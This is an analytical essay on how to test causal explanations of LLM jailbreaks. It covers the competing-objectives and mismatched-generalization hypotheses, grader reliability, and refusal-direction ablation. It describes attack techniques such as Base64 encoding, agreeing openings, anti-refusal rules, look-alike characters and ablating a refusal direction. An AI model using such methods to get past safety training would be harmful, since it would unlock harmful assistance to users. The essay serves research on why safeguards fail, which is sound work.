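# Standards of evidence for causal explanations of why a jailbreak works

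## What it means to explain a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a manipulation of a conversation, that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train them to do this on an enormous body of text, which gives them general abilities and a lot of knowledge that could help someone do harm. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant that helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. The part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse is called safety training.

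Safety training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, and people have found many ways to reach it. Some attacks wrap the request in a role-play. Others hide its meaning in a code or a rarely used language, spread it over several turns, or append a string found by automated search. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given attack. Cisco tested major chatbots and found none fully resistant (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a severity scale that grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easily someone can deploy it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

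One can grade an attack on all of those counts without knowing why it works. Researchers have proposed that an attack may set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, suppress an internal signal that produces refusal, or keep the model from detecting the harm. These are causal claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

### Inside the model

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list the model computes for one token at one layer. Each layer reads from a running activation, called the residual stream, and adds its own result back to it. Layers contain smaller parts, including neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token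 in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because refusals tend to show from the first word, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses the probabilities for the first token of the reply as a proxy for the whole reply, which takes less compute.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that models encode concepts along lines in this space, called directions. The strength of a concept in an activation **h** would then be the dot product **h·v**, where **v** is a vector of length one pointing along the concept's direction. This hypothesis has support for a number of concepts. The best known example in this field is the refusal direction, whose removal makes a model refuse less.

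Some tools only read activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a property, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many directions, most of them inactive at any moment, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. Other tools change the computation. Ablation removes a direction or component, steering adds a direction, and activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another.

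### A question with a contrast in it

Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, attributes this to the fact that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened *rather than* something else. A cause that explains the event against one alternative may not explain it against another. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of a sample of copper that burns green. We can ask why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned rather than not burning, or why this sample burned rather than the others, and each question needs its own answer.

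"Why did the model answer?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the answer is being compared with. Suppose a model refuses a plain request but answers it inside a role-play. If the question is why this model answered the role-play when a rival model refused it, facts about how the two developers trained their models could explain the difference. Those facts can't explain why the model answered the role-play after refusing the plain request, because the same trained model produced both replies. This second question is the central one in jailbreak research. Kumar and Ahuja build the comparison into their definition. They pair a refused original with a successful jailbreak and look for the smallest change to the jailbreak's internal representations that brings the refusal back.

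In Lipton's account, a contrastive explanation cites a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, but only if Jones did not have syphilis too. This is close to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind controlled experiments, which compares two cases that share every possible cause except one.

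A jailbreak prompt usually differs from the plain request in several ways. A role-play prompt, for example, is longer, has a different tone and format, and mentions different things, so comparing the two prompts leaves many possible causes. Lipton lists multiple differences among the problems that a fuller account would have to solve. He also observes that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, which is impossible with people. With a language model, a researcher can come very close by running the same prompt again with a single activation changed. Mueller (2024) similarly notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that experimenters control every node of a neural network, so they can obtain counterfactuals that a clinical trial cannot.

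Some philosophers deny that explanation is fundamentally contrastive. Michael Strevens, whose argument Shan reviews, holds that explaining why something happened does not require explaining why the alternatives did not happen. The dispute matters little for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak by definition has a refused version to compare it with.

### Three levels of explanation

The same question about why a jailbreak works can have different kinds of answers. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies this scheme to language models. An explanation of a jailbreak can describe how developers trained the model, what the model represents internally, or which components carry out the computation.

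Explanations based on how a model was trained can be surprisingly productive. Ku and colleagues describe work that reasoned from the training objective alone that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency ought not to matter. Tests confirmed this. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. But this result doesn't identify the representations or components responsible.

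Evidence about a model's components, conversely, can leave the role of training untested. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) examines attacks that exploit a model's tendency to continue text. The paper attributes that tendency to training on next-token prediction, a version of the competing-objectives hypothesis, and supports this account by scaling and ablating attention heads. Such experiments can establish that certain heads affect whether the attack works, but not that next-token prediction gave them this role. Establishing that would require varying the training and checking whether the heads or the vulnerability changed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of causal methods in language-model security, accordingly treats training-level and component-level analysis separately.

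Knowing what a model represents is also not enough to predict what it will do. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier findings that models often represent a request as harmful during a successful jailbreak and answer it anyway. They also cite work that located attention heads whose removal weakens refusal, but they class it as localization rather than explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that a mechanistic explanation needs both a *what*, the procedure the model follows, and a *where*, the parts that carry it out.

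Adding detail does not by itself explain a jailbreak. For any input, a researcher can write down every arithmetic step between the prompt and the reply. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this trace always exists and amounts to a formal proof that the model gives that output. The trace is true but explains almost nothing, because it does not show which of its billions of steps made the difference.

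### Causes as things one could change

What does it take for a step to make the difference? The philosopher James Woodward's answer, now widely used, is that X causes Y if some change to X alone would change Y. Woodward's encyclopedia entry *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. Moving the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

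P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm),

where "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. A probe that finds a weaker harm signal in successful jailbreaks has taken a barometer reading. The signal may produce refusal, or it may merely fall along with whatever does.

The word "alone" is important here. Under Woodward's conditions, a clean intervention on X fully determines X, affects Y only through X, is not itself caused by anything that affects Y by another route, and leaves Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial breaks the second condition when patients recover because they took a pill, regardless of what was in it. Steering can break it too. Pushing an activation far enough may stop the refusals simply by garbling the model's output, and a crude score that looks only for refusal phrases would count this as success. Lin and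 Liu (2026), in *Position*, use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions that must hold before an experimental result supports a causal claim.

The size of an effect follows from the same idea. It is the difference between two interventions in the same circumstances B:

effect of X on refusal = P(refusal | do(X = 1), B) − P(refusal | do(X = 0), B).

It is easy to overlook which kinds of prompt an explanation covers. A signal may cause a model to refuse plainly worded requests but have no influence inside a long role-play. Both findings would then be correct, but neither would generalise to the other kind of prompt.

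Interventions also rule out factors that sound relevant but make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) uses the old example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them. Likewise, an elaborate persona in a jailbreak prompt does not explain why the jailbreak works if the model would have answered without it. If removing the persona makes the model refuse, then the persona matters, but the test does not show how. The encyclopedia makes the same point about drug trials, which can establish that a drug works without revealing its mechanism.

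### Necessary, sufficient, and a toy model

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. These two tests check different things, and we can see why in a very small model.

Suppose refusal depends on two signals, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). A might mean "this is harmful" and B "this is a real request, not fiction". A plain harmful request turns both on, and the jailbreak turns both off. One model could refuse only if both signals are on (A AND B), while another could refuse if at least one is on (A OR B).

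| Experiment | Refuses if A AND B | Refuses if A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no change | refuses | refuses |
| Plain request, A removed | answers | refuses |
| Plain request, A and B removed | answers | answers |
| Jailbreak, no change | answers | answers |
| Jailbreak, A restored | answers | refuses |
| Jailbreak, A and B restored | refuses | refuses |

In the AND model, removing A while the model processes the plain request destroys refusal, so A is necessary. Restoring A during the jailbreak does not bring refusal back, because B is still off. If the attack had switched off only A, restoring it would have been enough. In the OR model, the results reverse. Removing A during the plain request changes nothing, because B keeps the refusal going, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that A plays no part. Restoring A during the jailbreak is enough to bring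 refusal back.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe this asymmetry for experiments on real models in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Removal tests necessity, restoration tests sufficiency, and neither result implies the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows how an automated search can go wrong in the same way when it restores one signal at a time in an AND arrangement. Restoring A alone has no effect, so the search discards A as irrelevant and finds only half the mechanism. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends running both kinds of experiment and combining the results.

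Sources disagree about how often real models behave like the OR column. Mueller compares this behavior to two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment, where the bottle would still break if either rock were taken away. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that parallel causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Researchers had instead found backup, in which a second component takes over once the first is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study where backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation showed only 30% of the original component's contribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination, meaning several causes that are each enough on their own, prevalent in neural networks. Part of the disagreement is over words, because the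 paper counts backup as overdetermination, while Mueller keeps that term for causes that act at the same time and treats backup as a separate form of redundancy. Both forms create a similar hazard for experimenters, since removing one component can understate what it contributed.

When a gene has a backup, geneticists switch off the backup first and then vary the gene of interest, as Woodward's entry describes. In the OR model, that means holding B at zero and then removing A, which makes the refusal disappear.

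### Stories that fit any result

Suppose a role-play attack succeeds, and someone explains that the fictional frame made the request look less harmful. Had the attack failed, the same person could have said that the frame made the request look more suspicious. Here, an explanation is post hoc if someone fitted it after the result and it would have fitted the opposite result too. Forming an explanation after the result is fine in itself, since most hypotheses begin with a surprising observation, but this one rules out neither result. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists falsifiability among the defining features of explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

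Measurements of the model's internals do not solve this problem by themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using a standard analysis, found apparently meaningful brain activity. The paper reports a similar result for language models. When a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, processes 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on its activations can still tell positive from negative reviews with better than trivial accuracy. Finding a concept in the activations is therefore poor evidence that the model computes or uses it. The paper proposes testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, starting with the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

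The role-play explanation could be tested in the same way, by predicting beforehand which fictional frames should fail or which internal signal should drop when a frame succeeds. The prediction about GPT-4's counting was testable in this sense, because equal accuracy at 29 and 30 would have counted against it.

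## Changing the prompt: tests of competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The easiest way to test an explanation of a jailbreak is to change one feature of the prompt and see whether the attack still works. Anyone who can send a model messages can do this, and outsiders can do little else with commercial models, whose internals are secret. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports the best-known tests of this kind, run on the leading models of spring 2023. Those models are long out of date, but later surveys and taxonomies still build on the paper's two hypotheses about why jailbreaks work.

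### Two hypotheses about training

The competing objectives explanation is that developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. One attack tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. This instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. A refusal is then a very unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed to something rarely refuse it in the next sentence. Another attack tells the model not to use apologies, disclaimers or common refusal words.

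Mismatched generalization can arise because pretraining, the long first stage of training, covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. There should be inputs that the model can understand and answer but that its safety training did not cover. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can learn Base64 from its pretraining text, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests written that way.

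Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks, including weakened variants and a baseline that sent each request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's adversarial testing, so the developers had already had a chance to train against them. They also tested the three strongest attacks on another 317 requests, written by GPT-4, that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at these requests until they had collected their data. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear.

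The strongest attack on GPT-4 combined five techniques drawn from both hypotheses and succeeded on 94% of the small set and 93% of the large one. Because the prompt changed five things at once, we can't tell from these success rates which of them mattered.

### Matched prompts

The more informative tests compare matched variants, prompts that differ mainly in the feature a hypothesis singles out. On GPT-4, requiring the model to open by agreeing succeeded on 22% of the 32 requests, against 6% when it had to open with a neutral greeting. Rules against refusing succeeded on 25%, while inverted rules that invited apologies and disclaimers succeeded on none. Base64 succeeded on 34% of requests when both the request and the reply were encoded, 9% when only the request was, and 6% when only the reply was.

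The paper gives rounded shares, but with 32 requests only one whole number fits each of them:

| Successes out of 32 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreeing opening | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Neutral opening | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rules against refusing | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Rules inverted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 request and reply | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Base64 request only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
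| Base64 reply only | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These are small numbers. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two variants were equally effective. For the openings on GPT-4 (7 against 2), the two-sided probability is about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a difference. For the rules (8 against 0), it is about 0.005, which is strong evidence.

Fisher's test treats the two groups as independent, although the same 32 requests appeared in both. A paired test would suit the design better, but it requires knowing which requests succeeded under each variant, and the tables give only totals. For the openings, the paired p-value must be between about 0.06 and 0.18, depending on how many requests succeeded under both variants. For the rules, it is about 0.008, because the inverted version never succeeded and so no request succeeded under both.

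The GPT-3.5 Turbo results strengthen the case that the opening matters. Successes rose from 1 to 9 between the two openings (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01), and the rules test also replicated, with 9 successes against 0. Claude v1.3 refused every request under both openings, so its results can't show whether the opening's wording matters. The rules did have some effect on Claude, with 5 successes against 0.

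The paper ranks encoded input above encoded output in importance. On GPT-4, this ranking rests on a difference of one request, 3 successes against 2. Rerunning the Base64 attacks on the GPT models to fix a typo changed the counts by up to one, and on Claude the order is reversed. The claim that encoding both input and output works better than encoding either alone has better support. Comparing 11 successes with 3 gives a probability of about 0.03, and the result looks rather like the AND arrangement in the toy model above, where changing one thing alone achieves little.

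All these probabilities apply to other requests of the same kind, but not to other wordings of the attack, because the experiment used only one agreeing opening and one neutral one. The agreeing opening was also a long, theatrical sentence in the voice of a gleeful villain, while the neutral one was a single word, so length, tone or the hint of a persona could each have contributed to the effect. A closer control would have been an equally long and theatrical sentence that didn't agree to anything.

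GPT-3.5's failure with Base64 serves as a capability control. Mismatched generalization requires an input that the model's abilities cover but its safety training doesn't, so the attack should fail on a model that lacks the ability. When both request and reply were encoded, 91% of GPT-3.5's replies were unclear and only 6% were refusals. It also failed a harmless question about a unicorn under the same encoding. The attack therefore failed mainly because the model couldn't read it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same pattern in later models, with a cipher attack that produces gibberish on GPT-4 but works on newer models that can use the cipher.

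### From the prompt back to the training

A matched pair of prompts, like the removal of a persona, can show that a feature of the prompt matters but not why. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization both explain the effect by how the model was trained, which the experiment did not vary.

The agreeing opening might work because helpfulness and fluent continuation outweigh safety, because safety training shaped only the first few words of a reply, or because models tend to continue whatever they have begun, harmful or not. All three explanations predict more successes after an agreeing opening than after a neutral one, so 7 successes against 2 would not distinguish between them, even if the numbers were larger.

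Wei and colleagues support the claim about training by pointing to the published training objective for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. It rewards the model for pleasing human raters but penalises it for drifting away from the pretrained model and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The objective therefore contains a trade-off between safety and pretraining. This makes competing objectives plausible as a general account, but it doesn't show that any particular attack exploits the trade-off.

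The authors acknowledged this gap. They could not inspect or retrain commercial models, and wrote that they were "limited to indirect confirmation of our hypotheses." Some later writing is less cautious. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) presents the two hypotheses as failure modes that researchers had "identified" and says jailbreaks stem from them.

### Can the two categories be wrong?

A more basic worry is that the categories could explain any result, like the post hoc stories above. Competing objectives does not specify in advance how strong each objective is, so it fits an attack's failure as well as its success. Mismatched generalization has a similar problem because developers rarely publish their safety training data. Outsiders tend to infer from an attack's success that the training missed some kind of input, and then explain the success by that gap.

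The labels can be flexible, as in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026). They combined several ways of framing a request to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. One framing on its own succeeded in 1 of 7 categories of harm, while the best combinations succeeded in 5. They interpret this as support for mismatched generalization, because the model had learned to handle each technique separately but not the combinations. But one of the framings presents harmful material as education, and they list educational framing under competing objectives. They also propose a third mechanism, that the combined tasks overload the model's ability to keep its instructions in order. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these mechanisms, and we would expect two techniques to work better than one under any of them.

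The original paper has some of this overlap too. Base64, its main example of mismatched generalization, works far better when the reply is also encoded. The paper likens the effect of a partly written encoded reply to that of an agreeing opening, its main example of competing objectives.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to refine the scheme. It narrows competing objectives to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, leaving out conflicts involving pretraining. It also adds two categories, lack of robustness, for harmful requests of which safety training had too few examples, and mixed attacks. An outsider would probably struggle to distinguish too few examples from none, and the mixed category gives a place to attacks that fit nowhere else. The paper acknowledges that the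 reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into seventeen finer mechanisms. When an attack fits more than one, it is classified only under the dominant one. Different people can then label an attack the same way, which helps in checking a benchmark's coverage, but the label doesn't establish that the mechanism caused the attack to work.

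The best reply to the charge is that the two categories are a source of hypotheses, and a source of hypotheses does not have to be refutable. A claim about one attack on one model with a stated comparison can be tested, and the claims in *Jailbroken* could have failed. GPT-4 might have answered just as often under the inverted rules. GPT-3.5 might have given harmful answers to Base64 requests while failing on harmless ones, which would have counted against the idea that the attack depends on the model's abilities.

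The competing-objectives explanation also implies a prediction that doesn't depend on measuring how strong each objective is. Adding pressure to comply should not make a model refuse more, if nothing else changes. That condition matters because the added pressure can itself become a signal to refuse. This seems to have happened with Claude v1.3, which refused even the unicorn question inside some role-play attacks, presumably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play.

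The reply seems right, but someone who accepts it can no longer cite the success of an attack as evidence for the category it belongs to. The categories do at least differ measurably in how useful the model's answers are. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that many mismatched-generalization attacks produce much less useful answers than their low refusal rates would suggest, probably because ciphers and rarely used languages make the task harder for the model.

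### The controls that encoding tests left out

The unicorn question was a weak control. Claude got it wrong when both the prompt and the response were in Base64, yet gave harmful answers to 12 of the 32 harmful requests in the same format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that the control was also a single prompt, that it was scored for correctness rather than refusal, and that no later paper continued using it.

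They ran a fuller version on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. The requests came in plain text, in plain text inside the attack's template (which announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it), and in the same template with letters swapped for look-alike characters. The measure of interest is the harm gap:

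harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

When requests were written in plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When they were written with look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero. A benchmark with only harmful requests would have shown the model to be nearly perfectly safe with look-alike characters.

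Most of this effect came from the template rather than the characters. In a separate run, the template alone, with nothing encoded, cut Llama's gap from 0.83 to 0.16. The template also accounted for most of the loss on Tülu-3-8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B it had almost no effect, and the characters caused the loss. An experimenter who compared only plain requests with fully encoded ones would have attributed the entire loss to the encoding.

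These results partly conflict with mismatched generalization as Wei and colleagues stated it. Their version predicts that a model will answer a harmful request that it can read and that its safety training didn't cover. With look-alike characters, all four models refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and Mistral-7B's refusals rose from 38% to 91%. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Unicode's bold mathematical letters, which Llama and Tülu could both read, refusals of harmful requests fell to 59% on Llama and 44% on Tülu, as the hypothesis predicts. If we count both results as failures of safety training to generalise, with too much refusal in one case and too little in the other, the hypothesis no longer predicts which way a model will err. A better version would have to explain why one unfamiliar script sets off refusals and another doesn't.

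Coverage can also be partial. Across the checkpoints released from successive stages of Tülu's later training, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 with look-alike characters. The training improved behaviour on encoded requests about as much as on plain ones, but the harm gap stayed about 0.35 lower for encoded requests. All of these results come from small models, and refusals of encoded harmful requests were close to the maximum, which leaves little room to see differences.

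### Is there an effect to explain?

An explanation of why an attack works is useful only if the attack does work. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that supposed jailbreaks often don't. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and illustrated it with a cut-off reply that seemed to begin instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the complete replies, they found them generally vacuous or incoherent, with nothing anyone could act on.

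When a model gives an incoherent answer instead of refusing, the lack of a refusal still needs explaining. But "why did the model not refuse?" and "why did the model give a harmful answer?" involve different contrasts and may have different answers. The difference is crucial for mismatched generalization because that hypothesis requires the model's abilities to extend to the strange input, and an incoherent answer suggests that they don't.

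Wei and colleagues did not grade on-topic answers for quality because they were studying how attacks get past refusal, though they remark that the answers often looked informative and accurate. Their "unclear" label also greatly affected the measured success rate. GPT-3.5 refused only 6% of requests under two-way Base64, so counting every non-refusal as a success would have given the attack a 94% success rate, compared with 3% under their labels.

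StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues built, has a language model judge whether a reply refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Refusals and willing replies with no content both score zero. The paper compared StrongREJECT and other graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On the same 0-to-1 scale, searching for refusal phrases overrated attacks by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01.

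The authors suspected that the older graders were so far off because jailbreaks make models less capable. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a poor answer from a safety-trained model may reflect either reluctance or inability. So they ran two experiments meant to rule out reluctance. In one, they tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice exam questions with the attacks applied. In both, the attacks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

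This tendency across attacks has exceptions. Attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request, persuasively or over several rounds, were among the most effective by StrongREJECT's measure. There is a real effect to explain in those cases, whereas the Scots Gaelic attack on GPT-4 may have had very little effect.

### How researchers grade success now

The choice of grader still matters a great deal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the results in three ways. Translation into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. They examined 50 of one model's replies to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts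 such replies as jailbreaks because they contain no refusal.

Lowering every reported success rate wouldn't fix this, because a stricter-sounding standard can produce a higher figure. Persuasive rewrites had a success rate of 6.7% under a classifier trained on human preferences, but 52.7% under StrongREJECT's criteria. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues for replacing the single verdict with several, to separate refusals, irrelevant answers and incoherent answers from relevant and accurate ones.

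The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*), ninety attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, each 100 times, with no attack and at a common setting that lets replies vary. Half of the requests got at least one reply that passed StrongREJECT's criteria, though the researchers put the figure at about 42% after reading the replies informally. An attack that gets 25 tries therefore needs a control in which the plain request also gets 25 tries. Otherwise, researchers may attribute a success to the prompt's wording when it came from repetition. The matched tests in *Jailbroken* largely avoid this problem because they compared single replies and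 had the model always choose its most probable next token.

Graders have improved. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two datasets. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, matched the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of replies, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. Both datasets are in English. One comes from the paper that introduced JADES, so JADES's lead there may partly reflect a shared idea of what counts as success. This is less of a concern because JADES also led on the other dataset.

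The MLCommons benchmark combines several of these precautions. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight models the same requests with and without an attack, and graded the replies with a group of language models calibrated against human labels. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Without the baseline, all 18.65% would have seemed to result from the attacks. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may have been reacting to signs of a jailbreak rather than to the harm in the request, but Maple and colleagues also list genuine robustness, failure to understand the altered prompt, and grading errors as possible explanations. Even after calibration, the graders tended to mark safe replies as unsafe.

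Grading errors of this size matter when comparing matched prompts. JADES had the lowest false-positive rate of the six graders Mu tested, 5.8% on the dataset that included refusals. At that rate, a grader would mark about two of 32 failed attacks as successes, as many as the neutral opening scored on GPT-4.

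## Removing and adding a refusal direction: the single-direction account and its revision

Experiments on prompts don't show what happens inside the model between the request and the reply. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also change the activations while the model runs. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work has confirmed that such directions control refusal but has also found many more of them.

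### From two averages to a direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations. Chat models wrap every message in a fixed template, and the researchers used the template tokens that follow the request, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to reply. At each layer and each of these positions, they computed the difference in means:

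**r** = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

Dividing **r** by its own length gives **r̂**, a vector of length one that points the same way.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, with a harmful average of (10, 5) and a harmless average of (7, 1). Then **r** = (3, 4), which has length 5, and **r̂** = (0.6, 0.8). Ablation replaces every activation **x** with

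**x′** = **x** − **r̂r̂**ᵀ**x**.

The term **r̂**ᵀ**x** is the dot product, which measures how far **x** extends along the direction. Multiplying it by **r̂** gives a vector, which the formula subtracts from **x**. For the harmful average, the dot product is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, so ablation subtracts (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3). For the harmless average, the dot product is 5, so ablation subtracts (3, 4) and also leaves (4, −3).

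Both averages end up at the same point, as they would in any number of dimensions, because they differ only by **r**. Individual requests keep their differences in every other direction, so an activation at (11, 8) would move to (3.2, −2.4).

In the example, ablation produces (4, −3), which is as far from the harmless average as the harmful average is. Ablation therefore does not simply turn a harmful request into a harmless one. It also disturbs harmless requests, so researchers have to check that the model still works properly afterwards.

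Steering adds **r** to the activation, which moves the harmless average from (7, 1) to the harmful average, (10, 5). Arditi and colleagues steered only at the layer that **r** came from, but they ablated at every layer so that later layers could not add the direction back.

### The claim of necessity and sufficiency

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested ablation on 100 harmful requests and steering on 100 harmless ones. They searched the replies for common refusal phrases and had a classifier label each reply to a harmful request as safe or unsafe.

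Without intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, sometimes with an invented reason. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

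Damage to the model probably doesn't explain the ablation result. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models performed about as well without the direction as with it. But accuracy fell consistently on a fourth, TruthfulQA, which covers topics such as misinformation and conspiracy theories that models may be reluctant to discuss.

The researchers chose each direction for its effect. Every layer and position gives its own **r**, so a model with 32 layers and five template positions would yield 160 candidates. They tried all the candidates on separate validation requests and kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and produced it when added, while changing little else. This selection doesn't inflate the final results, because the test requests were new. But the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does to behaviour. The researchers call their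 work an "existence proof" and acknowledge that the direction could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

The paper's own results show that necessity also depends on the circumstances. In a further test on 159 harmful requests, the researchers measured how often models gave harmful answers after the direction was removed, both with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message).

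| Model, direction removed | Harmful answers with system prompt | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt in place, Llama 2 70B almost never gave a harmful answer, even after researchers removed the refusal direction. Some of the replies not counted as harmful may have been poor answers rather than refusals, but without the system prompt, the same model gave harmful answers 62.9% of the time. This resembles the OR arrangement in the toy model of refusal, where a second signal maintains refusal after the first is removed. Unlike Qwen's, Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording alone doesn't explain the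 difference between the models.

The claim of sufficiency is also limited. Adding the direction to a harmless request shows that the direction can produce a refusal. To show that suppressing the direction explains a jailbreak, a researcher would need to restore it during the attack and see whether the refusal returned. Neither of the main experiments used a jailbreak prompt, although the paper reports that one adversarial suffix suppressed the direction in one small model.

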